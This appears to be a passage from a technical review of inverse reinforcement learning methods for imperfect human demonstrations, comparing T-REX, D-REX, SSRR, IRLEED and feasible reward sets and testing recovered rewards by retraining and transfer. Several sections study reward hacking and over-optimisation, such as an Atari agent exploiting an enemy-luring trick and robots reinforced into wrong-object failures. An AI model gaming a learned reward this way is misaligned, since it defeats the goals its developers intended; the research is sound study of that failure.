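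Simulation removes both problems, which makes it good at finding failures. A single simulated habit that keeps an agent from the goal shows that an algorithm is not safe against habits in general. Successes in simulation carry over less well to human demonstrations. Perdikis's algorithm coped with random actions at more than half of all steps, but those actions were independent of one another and equally likely everywhere. The Lunar Lander players made systematic errors, misjudging gravity in the same direction and erring most where the pad was hardest to reach.

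Simulations also provide little evidence of how often a given error occurs in practice. On the 14-by-14 grids, overconfidence about slipping lowered an exact planner's performance by less than one percentage point, while noise lowered it by almost 90. The relevant figure for a dataset of human driving depends on how the drivers err.

In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew the players' goal, so they could compare what people were trying to do with what they did. A developer could collect similar data by asking demonstrators to carry out a few assigned tasks before the real one, much as the 7,000 tasks with known rewards let a network learn a planner's biases. This assumes that people pursue only the assigned goal and make the same kinds of mistakes when the goal is their own. It would also be better to keep each person's data separate. Hong and colleagues combined ten players' data into one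 imitated policy, which can hide a habit that only one player has.

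## Methods designed for imperfect demonstrators

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a demonstrator's mistakes from their preferences. A method designed for imperfect demonstrators therefore needs extra information. Some methods assume that most of the data is good. Others need a ranking of the demonstrations, a record of who gave each one, or a limit on how badly each person performed. If this information is wrong, the reward may be wrong too, and the demonstrations may not reveal the error.

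### Discounting bad steps

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, assumed that most demonstrated actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. Their main example is taxi records. Most drivers with a passenger take an efficient route, but a new driver may misjudge some roads, and a dishonest one may take a detour to raise the fare.

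Their method is a form of Bayesian IRL that gives each recorded action its own reliability α, between 0 and 1, whereas Ramachandran and Amir used a single α for all the data. An action with an α of 0 provides no evidence about the reward. In the earlier two-choice example, the better action was worth 2.20 more than the worse one. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the model's probability of the worse action from 10% to 45% and reduces the effect of a recorded mistake on the estimated preference to about a sixteenth of what it was.

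The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the reward.
2. Estimate the reliability of each action, given this reward and a prior that favours values of α close to 1.
3. Re-estimate the reward, giving more weight to the more reliable actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

The prior determines how readily the algorithm reduces an action's influence. Zheng and colleagues wrote α as exp(−x²) and gave x a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. A bell curve with the same peak height also favours reliable actions, but it makes very unreliable ones too improbable. At the peak height used in the experiments, the density at α = 0.01 is about 137 times as high under the Laplace distribution as under the bell curve, so a badly wrong action can lose nearly all its influence.

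The tests used grids with random costs, where 10% of trajectories had a reliability of around 0.1 and the rest around 0.9. The method recovered the reward more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL or a version with the bell curve, and it was better at identifying the bad trajectories. However, the errors in the tests came from the same formula that the method assumes.

A less artificial test used taxi data from Shenzhen, with more than 3,000 trajectories over about 500 road segments. In the training data, 10% of the trajectories came from empty taxis or were ones that people had labelled as detours. The method gave higher probabilities to the held-out routes of occupied taxis than either alternative did. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the test shows only that the method predicted routes better, which is weaker evidence than showing that it recovered the correct reward.

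The method fails when most demonstrators are wrong, because it scores each action against a reward fitted to the same data. If most drivers share a bad habit, the fitted reward favors the habit, and the method rates the few drivers without it as unreliable.

A correct action can also look like a mistake because it is rare. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, give the example of a robot arm that spends most of its time moving and very little grasping, although the task fails without the grasp. Their filter therefore compares how isolated each recorded state or action is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. They label the less unusual half of the data as clean and train a generative model on it to repair the rest. The method learns a policy rather than a reward, but it also depends on a majority, since it assumes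 that at least half of the data is sound.

### Ranking the demonstrations

If someone can say which demonstrations are better, an algorithm can learn from poor ones without a good majority. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). A neural network gives each state a reward, and the totals for two trajectories A and B determine how likely B is to rank higher:

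P(B ranks above A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If the predicted rewards total 2 for trajectory A and 3 for trajectory B, the probability that B ranks higher is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible. To get more examples from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares short excerpts and labels each pair by the ranks of the full trajectories they come from. A new agent then trains on the learned reward.

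In eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 demonstrations from an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven games, including Breakout, where it scored 221 against 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

A high score did not always mean the learned reward was accurate. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones, and the agent lost by two points on average. In separate tests on simulated robots, agents trained on the learned reward plus a standard penalty for using too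 much force.

T-REX can tolerate some errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. These errors were swaps between neighbouring trajectories, which are the easiest to confuse and probably the least harmful. The researchers also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. With ties removed, the most common answer for each pair agreed with the true scores 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On the simulated robots, the agent producing the demonstrations was improving over time, so ranking them by when they were produced worked about as well as ranking them by true score in most cases.

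These errors were mostly random, but rankers who consistently prefer fast, dangerous driving would teach the network that preference, and more comparisons would only reinforce it. T-REX also needs demonstrations that differ in the relevant behavior. If every driver brakes late, the network can't learn from the comparisons whether braking earlier would be better.

### Creating a ranking by adding noise

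Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a ranker. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), makes its own bad demonstrations:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run this policy several times at each of several noise levels, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
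3. Rank every run above all runs with more noise.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new agent on the reward.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than random and that performance gets steadily worse as noise is added. The learned reward then favours whatever is common in clean runs and rare in noisy ones.

The paper also gives a condition that guarantees a new agent will outperform the demonstrator:

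J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ).

J is the expected true return, e is the largest reward error in any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from that of the best policy. With a discount rate of 0.9, the demonstrator's shortfall must be more than 20 times the largest reward error, even if ε_Φ is zero. On the five-by-five grid, where the shortfall can't exceed 0.478, the error in every state would have to be below about 0.024. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor and the reward is very accurate.

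Ranking helps with accuracy because every comparison rules out some rewards, including the one that is zero everywhere. The paper proves that if the comparisons were random, about seven would eliminate 99% of the possible rewards. Comparisons made by adding noise to a single policy are not random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Habits can break D-REX's assumption that adding noise to a copied policy makes it perform worse. On the Delft grid, a habit sometimes kept an agent from reaching the goal. If a copied policy steps back and forth between two cells, a few random moves can free it, so the noisy runs do better and D-REX ranks the runs in the wrong order. Even when noise does make performance worse, a habit may appear most often in the clean runs because random actions interrupt it, and D-REX would then reward the habit.

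### Measuring how much the noise hurts

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found another problem with D-REX, which is that it uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. They proved that for three runs at different noise levels, D-REX's training loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two, so noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% would produce the same three totals as 0%, 50% and 100%.

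When noise was added to trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, their performance usually followed an S-shaped curve as the noise increased. The curve's position and steepness depended on the task. S-shaped curves fitted the results with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship D-REX assumes.

Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without knowing the true reward. It starts with an initial reward and a policy from adversarial IRL. SSRR runs the policy with different amounts of noise, scores each run with the initial reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward so that each run's total reward matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. The researchers also added noise during adversarial IRL so that the initial reward would be trained on more of the states that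 noisy runs reach.

The table shows how closely total learned reward tracked total true reward across trajectories, and how much true reward a new agent earned as a percentage of the average demonstration's.

| Simulated robot | Correlation, SSRR | Correlation, D-REX | Return, SSRR | Return, D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.845 | 263% | 149% |
| Hopper | 0.940 | −0.023 | 292% | 139% |
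| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 341% | 189% |

The correlations for SSRR average about 0.95, and its gains over the demonstrator are 163%, 192% and 241%. (The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 141%, which conflicts with its results and with its average gain of 199%.)

The correlations are averages over five attempts, but Chen and colleagues trained the agents whose returns they report only on the reward from each method's attempt that best correlated with the true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't select this way and might get lower returns. The correlations also cover a limited set of trajectories. A reward can match the true one on every tested trajectory and still have a false peak elsewhere, as the Mirage reward did.

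Much of SSRR's advantage came from how it generated the noisy runs. With runs from ordinary adversarial IRL, the correlation for Ant fell from 0.970 to 0.615. With runs from a copied policy, the correlation for Hopper fell from 0.940 to −0.050. SSRR also judges how much the noise hurts performance by using an initial reward learned from the same flawed demonstrations. If that reward scores noisy runs wrongly, fitting a smooth curve to the scores may not correct the mistake.

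The researchers also tested SSRR on a real robot arm that plays table tennis. They guided the arm through five deliberately weak topspin strokes. The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations, and the ball dropped more sharply. This comparison counted only successful strokes. The robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts with SSRR, compared with 20% with adversarial IRL.

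### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When several people give demonstrations, the differences between them may provide information about their errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assumed that all demonstrators share a true reward r, but that demonstrator i sees it with a personal bias bᵢ and acts on it with a personal precision βᵢ:

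πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the value of an action under the biased reward r + bᵢ. Their method, IRLEED, estimates r, the biases and the precisions together. It first uses its current estimates to predict how each demonstrator would behave, then compares the predictions with the recordings and makes three adjustments:

- It changes each bias to bring the prediction for that demonstrator closer to the recording.
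- It changes the shared reward to reduce the mismatch across all demonstrators, giving more weight to the precise ones.
- It lowers a demonstrator's precision if the predicted behaviour earns more of that person's perceived reward than the recorded behaviour does, and raises it if the predicted behaviour earns less.

IRLEED was tested on a grid with five simulated demonstrators, whose biases were drawn at random around zero. Across 121 combinations of bias and precision, its policy did 30.3% better on average than the one from maximum entropy IRL. The improvement was especially large for precise demonstrators with strong biases.

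In other tasks, they compared IRLEED with a standard method that treats all demonstrations alike. In Lunar Lander, when the simulated pilots were both biased and imprecise, IRLEED's return was 1.28 times the best demonstrator's, and the standard method's was 0.68 times. For two Atari games, the researchers combined demonstrations from a trained agent with recordings of human players. The human recordings had different colours and frame rates, and neither method did well on them alone. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the standard method on average. In Space Invaders, adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 and left the standard method's almost unchanged. On the simulated hopping robot, IRLEED did better than the standard method with a mixture of one expert trajectory and two worse ones, but worse than it would have with the expert trajectory alone.

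Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the recovered reward itself only on the grid. They also acknowledge that the true reward is one of many solutions. If an algorithm adds any amount to the shared reward and subtracts the same amount from every bias, its predictions don't change. It could even set the shared reward to zero and put everything into the biases.

IRLEED discourages this by penalising large biases. In a simple case where the algorithm has already found each person's perceived reward, a squared penalty would make the shared reward the plain average of them. If some drivers overvalue speed and others undervalue it, these errors partly cancel. But if every driver overvalues speed by the same amount, the shared reward contains the full error and IRLEED estimates the drivers' biases as zero. The grid experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because its biases were independent and centred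 on zero.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that uses demonstrators' identities differently. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal behaviour with the same suboptimal behaviour, in different proportions. The algorithm trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator each recorded step came from, and uses the predictions to score how likely the step is to be optimal. It then estimates each demonstrator's skill from the scores and repeats the process. A new agent trains on a reward based on the scores, and its behaviour helps to refine them.

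The demonstrations don't show which of the two behaviours is the good one, since swapping the labels explains the data equally well. The method therefore needs an expert to judge at least one step. Its reported results are comparable to training only on optimal demonstrations, even when just 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. One expert judgement takes little effort, but it can't correct the model if different demonstrators have different bad habits.

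### Keeping every reward that fits

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extends this idea to people who make mistakes, without modelling how the mistakes arise. The developer specifies a limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the algorithm discards every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit.

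The algorithm describes behaviour by an occupancy d, which gives the discounted share of time that an agent spends on each state-action pair. The average reward of a policy is then r · d, the sum of each pair's reward times its share. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1 over all pairs, so that the limits have a fixed scale. A reward r remains possible if every demonstrator k satisfies

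max over d′ of (r · d′) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ.

For any particular alternative d′, this is a linear inequality in r, so a standard linear programming algorithm can search the remaining rewards.

Suppose there is only one choice, between A and B, and the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first demonstrator picks A 70% of the time, so their true shortfall is 0.3. If the developer declares a limit of exactly 0.3 on the shortfall, the reward for A minus the reward for B can range from −0.43 to 1. A second demonstrator picks A 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.1. If the reward favoured B, this person would be choosing wrongly nine times in ten, so the limit allows only a slight preference for B. The range shrinks to between −0.11 and 1.

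Adding a demonstrator can never make the set larger, because it only adds a constraint. It makes the set strictly smaller whenever some remaining reward would put the new person over their limit. The paper proves that this is certain to happen if

ε < (share of the new demonstrator's time on unvisited pairs) / (number of pairs already visited).

This is because one possible reward is spread evenly over the visited pairs and is zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one loses reward by going elsewhere. If there are 50 visited pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20% of the time outside them, a limit below 0.004 on its loss excludes this reward.

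### When the right rewards remain

Two more theorems give conditions under which the remaining rewards are close to those that make the truly optimal behaviour best. The mismatch is the largest shortfall of the optimal behaviour under any remaining reward. Both theorems assume that no declared limit is too low.

The first theorem applies when a demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, behaves nearly optimally. The mismatch is at most the total difference between this behaviour and optimal behaviour across all state-action pairs, plus the declared limit (for several demonstrators, the average of their limits with the same weights). In the example with A and B, the second demonstrator differs from optimal behaviour by 0.1 on each action and has a declared limit of 0.1, so the mismatch is at most 0.3, and its actual value is 0.11.

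The second theorem doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal. It is enough for the demonstrators' limits to expose every bad reward, meaning every reward under which the optimal behaviour would fall short by more than a chosen amount δ. For each bad reward, there must be a good reward and a demonstrator that meet two conditions. Under the good reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of their limit. Under the bad reward, the optimal behaviour has a larger advantage over the demonstrator than it has under the good one. The demonstrator's shortfall under the bad reward is then the sum of

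- the optimal behaviour's shortfall, which is more than δ;
- the increase in its advantage over the demonstrator, which is positive;
- the demonstrator's shortfall under the good reward, which is at least ε − δ.

The total is more than ε, so the algorithm discards the bad reward. If it discards every bad reward, the mismatch is at most δ. Together, people with different gaps in their knowledge can therefore reveal what none of them knows alone, provided their limits are fairly tight.

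The paper constructs cases where other methods fail even though the first theorem guarantees an almost perfect result. In one, a single good demonstrator nearly always picks A, while a large group always picks B. Maximum entropy IRL follows the group, even if its temperatures account for the declared limits. The feasible set almost completely rules out preferences for B because the good demonstrator's tight limit is one of its constraints.

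In another case, T-REX learns to reward a mediocre action even though all its comparisons are correct. The comparisons rank two mediocre demonstrators and a good one above a bad one, but never compare the good demonstrator with the mediocre ones. Adding those comparisons would correct the error, which weakens the example as an objection to T-REX.

### Tests on a grid and a language model

The tests used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one set, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and each knew a different one. The table gives the shortfall of the behaviour that is optimal under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

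| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The tests in which each demonstrator used only one portal support the second theorem. No demonstrator outperformed the others, but together they covered all the portals. Maximum entropy IRL hardly benefited from this coverage, because at each portal almost everyone took the long way round. The researchers fixed its temperature at 1.0, so the comparison doesn't show how a method that estimates each person's skill, such as IRLEED, would have performed.

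The score is also the reverse of regret, since it measures how much recovered reward an agent would lose by following the true one. A constant reward gets a perfect score of 0 and always satisfies the constraints, but it teaches an agent nothing. To avoid it, the algorithm selects, from the rewards that satisfy the constraints, the one that best separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline, such as a random policy. A low score is therefore encouraging, but the researchers didn't train new agents to see how much true reward they would earn.

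The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score replies to arithmetic problems. Each problem needed between one and five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing or raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the trained model scored a correct reply above one with a single wrong tool. It averaged 0.702 for the feasible-set method and 0.323 for maximum entropy IRL, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

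Some of this advantage may arise because the feasible-set method also received an example of a bad reply to each problem, in which "unknown" replaced every tool. The demonstrators made this same mistake, so the method could learn to discount it. Maximum entropy IRL received only the demonstrators' replies, in which "unknown" was usually the most common answer. The researchers also tested the model only on choosing between two finished replies. They did not train a model to write replies that score highly, which might have exposed other errors in the reward.

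### When the declared limit is too low

Both recovery theorems depend on the limits the developer declares. In the example with A and B, suppose the developer declares a limit of 0.1 for the first demonstrator, whose true shortfall is 0.3. The reward for A can then exceed the reward for B by at most 0.33, so the algorithm discards the true reward, under which the difference is 1. More recordings of the same person or more demonstrators would not restore it, because new constraints can only remove rewards.

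The basic constraints can never produce an empty set, because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any limits. The developer therefore can't use an empty set to detect that the limits conflict with the demonstrations. A limit that is too high is safer than one that is too low because it keeps the true reward, but it also keeps more wrong ones.

When the limits are unknown, the paper recommends starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them, while monitoring performance on validation data and how far the learned reward violates the constraints. This requires an independent way to judge performance. All the experiments used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so they don't show how quickly the results worsen when the limits are wrong.

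Even correct limits ensure only that the true reward is among the candidates. If all the demonstrators share a habit that a random policy lacks, choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from that policy may select one that rewards the habit.

### What a developer has to know in advance

| Method | What it needs | Can the demonstrations confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Most actions are nearly optimal | No, because a habit shared by most people looks reliable |
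| T-REX | A mostly correct ranking | Not by themselves, though disagreement between rankers can reveal haphazard errors |
| D-REX and SSRR | Adding noise makes performance worse | No, someone has to judge the noisy runs |
| IRLEED | Who gave each demonstration, and biases that roughly cancel | No, a shared bias looks like part of the reward |
| Pan and colleagues | Who gave each demonstration, one shared kind of bad behaviour, and at least one expert judgement | Not fully, because the data can't show which behaviour is good |
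| Feasible reward sets | An upper limit on each person's shortfall | No, because some reward always satisfies the limits |

The automatic ranking in D-REX or SSRR is easier to check than some of the other requirements. A developer can show people pairs of runs with different amounts of noise and ask which is better. If they often prefer the noisier run, the ranking is unsafe. This takes far fewer judgements than ranking a whole dataset, but it won't reveal a habit that the judges share or don't notice.

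Limits on how far people fall short of the best possible behaviour are harder to check by eye, because perhaps no one has demonstrated that behaviour. The developer could estimate the shortfall by assigning people tasks with known rewards, like those suggested in the previous section, but would have to add a generous margin if the real task is harder.

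## Training new agents on the recovered reward

To run a retraining test, a developer freezes the recovered reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and scores that agent by the true reward. T-REX and D-REX train a new agent this way because they finish learning the reward before they train the agent. Adversarial IRL and many other methods train an agent while they learn the reward, and researchers often score that agent instead of training a new one.

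An agent trained alongside a recovered reward can do well even when new agents trained on that reward fail. This happened with adversarial IRL in the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues. New agents trained on the true reward succeeded in the same maze, so the maze was not too hard to learn.

The original agent can do well even when the final reward is poor, because it learns from a series of rewards. When it starts to exploit an error in one of them, its behaviour moves away from the demonstrations, and the algorithm lowers the reward for that behaviour. By the end, the agent rarely leaves the states that the demonstrators visited, so the final reward only has to be accurate there. A new agent begins with random actions and has to reach those states using the final reward alone.

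A developer who only needs an agent for the original environment could keep the original agent and discard the reward. But then the algorithm has in effect learned a policy, and the developer can't rely on the reward to train a different or more capable agent.

### When a better agent leaves a worse reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied these failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses some for effort. They learned the reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent trained on the current reward and produced 50-step clips of its behaviour. A program then picked the better clip of each pair, using the true reward and the same probability formula as T-REX, and a neural network updated the reward to fit these choices. They repeated this cycle 50 times, with 2,000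 comparisons in total.

The researchers varied how many steps the original agent could take during this process, from 1 million to 8 million, without changing the number of comparisons. For each step limit, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward, making 50 retraining runs per limit. The new agents used the same learning algorithm and settings as the original.

Larger budgets improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. A developer who chose the budget based on the original agent's performance would have picked the reward that was worst for training new agents. The 50 runs are weaker evidence than 50 separate rewards would be, because any flaws in a reward affect all five agents trained on it.

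With 8 million steps, almost all the clips showed fast running, while with 1 million the clips covered a much wider range of performance. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network trained on mostly good clips overfitted to them and gave poor guidance to a new agent. They did not test this separately, for example by changing the mix of clips while keeping the budget fixed. On a ten-by-ten grid, however, larger budgets did not noticeably harm new agents, although the reward's EPIC distance from the true one began to grow after 400,000 steps.

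### High rewards in places the data missed

The cause is easier to see in their second task, where a wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. When a single network supplied the reward, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agent performed about the same in both cases, so its performance didn't reveal the problem with the single-network reward.

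The original agent spent most of its time inside, so few comparisons included the outside room. The network still assigns a reward to every outside cell, and some of these rewards are high by accident. If one is higher than the reward for staying inside, the policy that maximizes the learned reward is to go there.

Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different accidental errors. Suppose the inside room is worth 10 per step and a network's errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4. The chance that at least one of these cells scores above 10 is about 71%. The average of five such networks has a standard deviation of 4/√5, or about 1.8, and the chance falls to about two in a million. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, so the improvement would be smaller. If all five learn from demonstrators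 with the same habit, averaging does not remove the effect of that habit.

### What carries over to demonstrations

The HalfCheetah results don't show how often rewards learned from demonstrations fail, but those rewards should have the same coverage problem, probably in a worse form. Comparisons usually include some poor behaviour and label it as worse. Good demonstrations, like the 8-million-step dataset, provide little evidence about what a new agent would do early in training. Maximum entropy and adversarial IRL partly compensate by contrasting the demonstrations with the behaviour of an agent in training. However, this adds evidence only about the states that agent visits, and the adversarial rewards in PointMaze still failed.

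McKinney and colleagues note, however, that new agents matched the expert when trained on rewards from *f-IRL* (2020), a method that adjusts the reward until an agent visits the same states as the expert.

The program that made the comparisons also followed exactly the behavioural model that the algorithm assumed, so the failures arose without any misspecification. Human demonstrations would add the effects of habits. Random slips weaken the inferred preferences, but they also take demonstrators into states that a perfect performance would never reach, which may leave fewer states with accidentally high rewards.

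### A wrong reward that passes

A new agent can also behave perfectly when trained on a wrong reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach state A, B or C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

Noisy demonstrations can easily produce this error. Suppose a demonstrator aims for A but tends to drift towards C after missing it. Out of 1,000 demonstrations, 900 end in A, 60 in C and 40 in B. A Boltzmann model fitted to these demonstrations ranks C above B, with log-odds of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A retraining test in the original environment gives zero regret, however many agents the developer trains.

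The developer could find the error by blocking A and training another agent. If there are n possible destinations, the developer could block the agent's choice each time and retrain, which would reveal the complete ranking after n − 1 runs. This is impractical in a large environment, but a developer can still test changes that are likely to occur in use, such as a closed road or a damaged part.

### Tests in changed environments

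In a transfer test, researchers learn a reward in one environment and use it to train a new agent in another. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced two influential examples in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In the PointMaze task, the wall moves so that the new agent must pass it on the other side. In the other task, a four-legged robot called Ant must walk after the researchers shorten and disable its two front legs.

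In the changed maze, agents reached the goal consistently only with adversarial IRL rewards that depended on the state alone. A reward that can also depend on the action may include terms, like those in the slippery-grid example, that make no difference under the original dynamics but change the best policy under new ones. A state-only reward can include fewer such terms, but it can't directly represent a preference about actions, such as HalfCheetah's penalty for effort.

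Later results were less encouraging. The state-only adversarial reward that Gleave and colleagues tested failed to train new agents in either version of PointMaze. *f-IRL* repeated the Ant test with 16 trajectories from a trained expert and could not reproduce the published performance of adversarial IRL. When trained on the reward from f-IRL's own method, the damaged robot learned to crawl forwards, using its disabled legs as supports. Adversarial IRL can therefore produce transferable rewards, but not reliably. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended the tests to an Ant with legs twice as long.

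A more recent method, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), limits how much the reward can change at each update to keep learning stable. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) learned a reward for Lunar Lander in still air, then trained an agent on it with random wind. They show the results as pictures of landings, most of them successful. Without success rates, or agents trained on the true reward in the same wind, it is hard to tell whether the failures came from the reward or from the harder task.

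Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning (LFIRL) is a useful case because it recovers a reward without training an agent alongside it. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a generative model to imitate the expert's actions. They use this model to estimate the value of each action, then derive the reward from those values. Finally, they train new agents on the reward in the original environment, which tests retraining but not transfer to other environments. The table shows how often the new agents succeeded in three mazes and how closely the recovered reward tracked the true one in each.

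| Maze | Correlation with true reward | Success rate of new agents |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 0.83 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 31% |

The recovered reward was about as accurate in the large maze as in the U-shaped one, but agents trained on it succeeded less than a third as often in the large maze. A longer route gives an agent more chances to encounter an error in the reward, and it is harder to learn even when the reward is perfect. Training agents on the true reward in the same mazes would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

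None of these studies was designed to test corrupted demonstrations. PIRO and LFIRL learned from expert data with no added errors, as did *f-IRL* in the Ant test. In the previous section's experiments, methods such as D-REX learned from poor demonstrations but trained their new agents in the original environment. A better experiment would learn one reward from clean demonstrations and another from biased ones, then train agents on each, with and without a change to the environment. This would show whether a bias that does little harm in the original environment does more harm after a change.

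### Why stronger training finds more errors

The result also depends on how hard the new agent optimises the reward. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one.

Suppose half of an untrained agent's attempts fail, 49.9% succeed and 0.1% exploit an error. The learned reward is 0 for a failure, 1 for a success and 2 for an exploit, while the true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. Let training multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(λ × learned reward), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimisation.

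| λ | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Attempts that exploit the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 8 | 1.86 | 0.14 | 86% |

At λ = 2, a developer who watched 50 attempts would have about an even chance of seeing no exploits, and the agent would look much better than before training. At λ = 8, most attempts are exploits.

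*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a similar curve from 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation moved the policy further from its starting point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation strengthens or reverses exactly once. Under those conditions, a true reward that has risen and started to fall will not recover with more optimisation. But while it is still rising, the developer can't tell whether it will later fall. The theorem concerns methods that choose among a model's outputs, so it may not apply to agents that learn over many steps.

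An inaccurate reward does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of adding the same constant to every output's score, which makes all the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. The harmful errors are those that favour behaviour which training then makes more common.

*CriticHack* (2026) examines this mechanism in simulated robots. After training on a learned reward that scores camera input, the robots more often acted on the wrong object, for instance by opening the wrong drawer. One possible cause was that the reward gave these failures above-average scores, so training reinforced them. To test this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the output of a second model, which judged whether the task had succeeded and scored wrong-object failures below average. Training on the product raised the success rate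 by 15.5 percentage points (±3.6) but did not detectably change the rate of wrong-object failures (−0.6 points, ±2.8).

They also trained robots on actual task completion. Success rose by 12 to 19 points in every run, and wrong-object failures did not increase in any of them. This suggests that the learned reward, not the training algorithm, made these failures more common. The second model's training data had correct labels from the simulator and included behaviour from robots that had already trained on learned rewards. Few developers would have such data at the start.

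### The cost of retraining, and whether it comes too late

A useful retraining test needs many runs. If a third of new agents would fail on a reward, a single run will show no failure two times in three, and five runs will show none 13% of the time. Testing five agents in each of four environments takes 20 training runs, and the developer must repeat them after every change to the reward. If a trustworthy reference reward exists, the developer can first rule out some poor candidate rewards with a quick comparison such as EPIC.

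Retraining can also make a good reward look bad. Gleave and colleagues point out that an agent may do badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise the reward. A developer can check for this by totalling the learned reward for the agent and for the demonstrations. If the agent scores lower than the demonstrations, it has not optimised the reward well, and its failure is weak evidence that the reward is wrong. If it scores higher but behaves worse, the reward is at fault.

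A more basic objection is that a retraining test requires training on the reward before the developer knows whether that is safe. If the agent controls a car or a hospital system, it could find a false peak in the reward during the test and cause the harm that the test was supposed to prevent.

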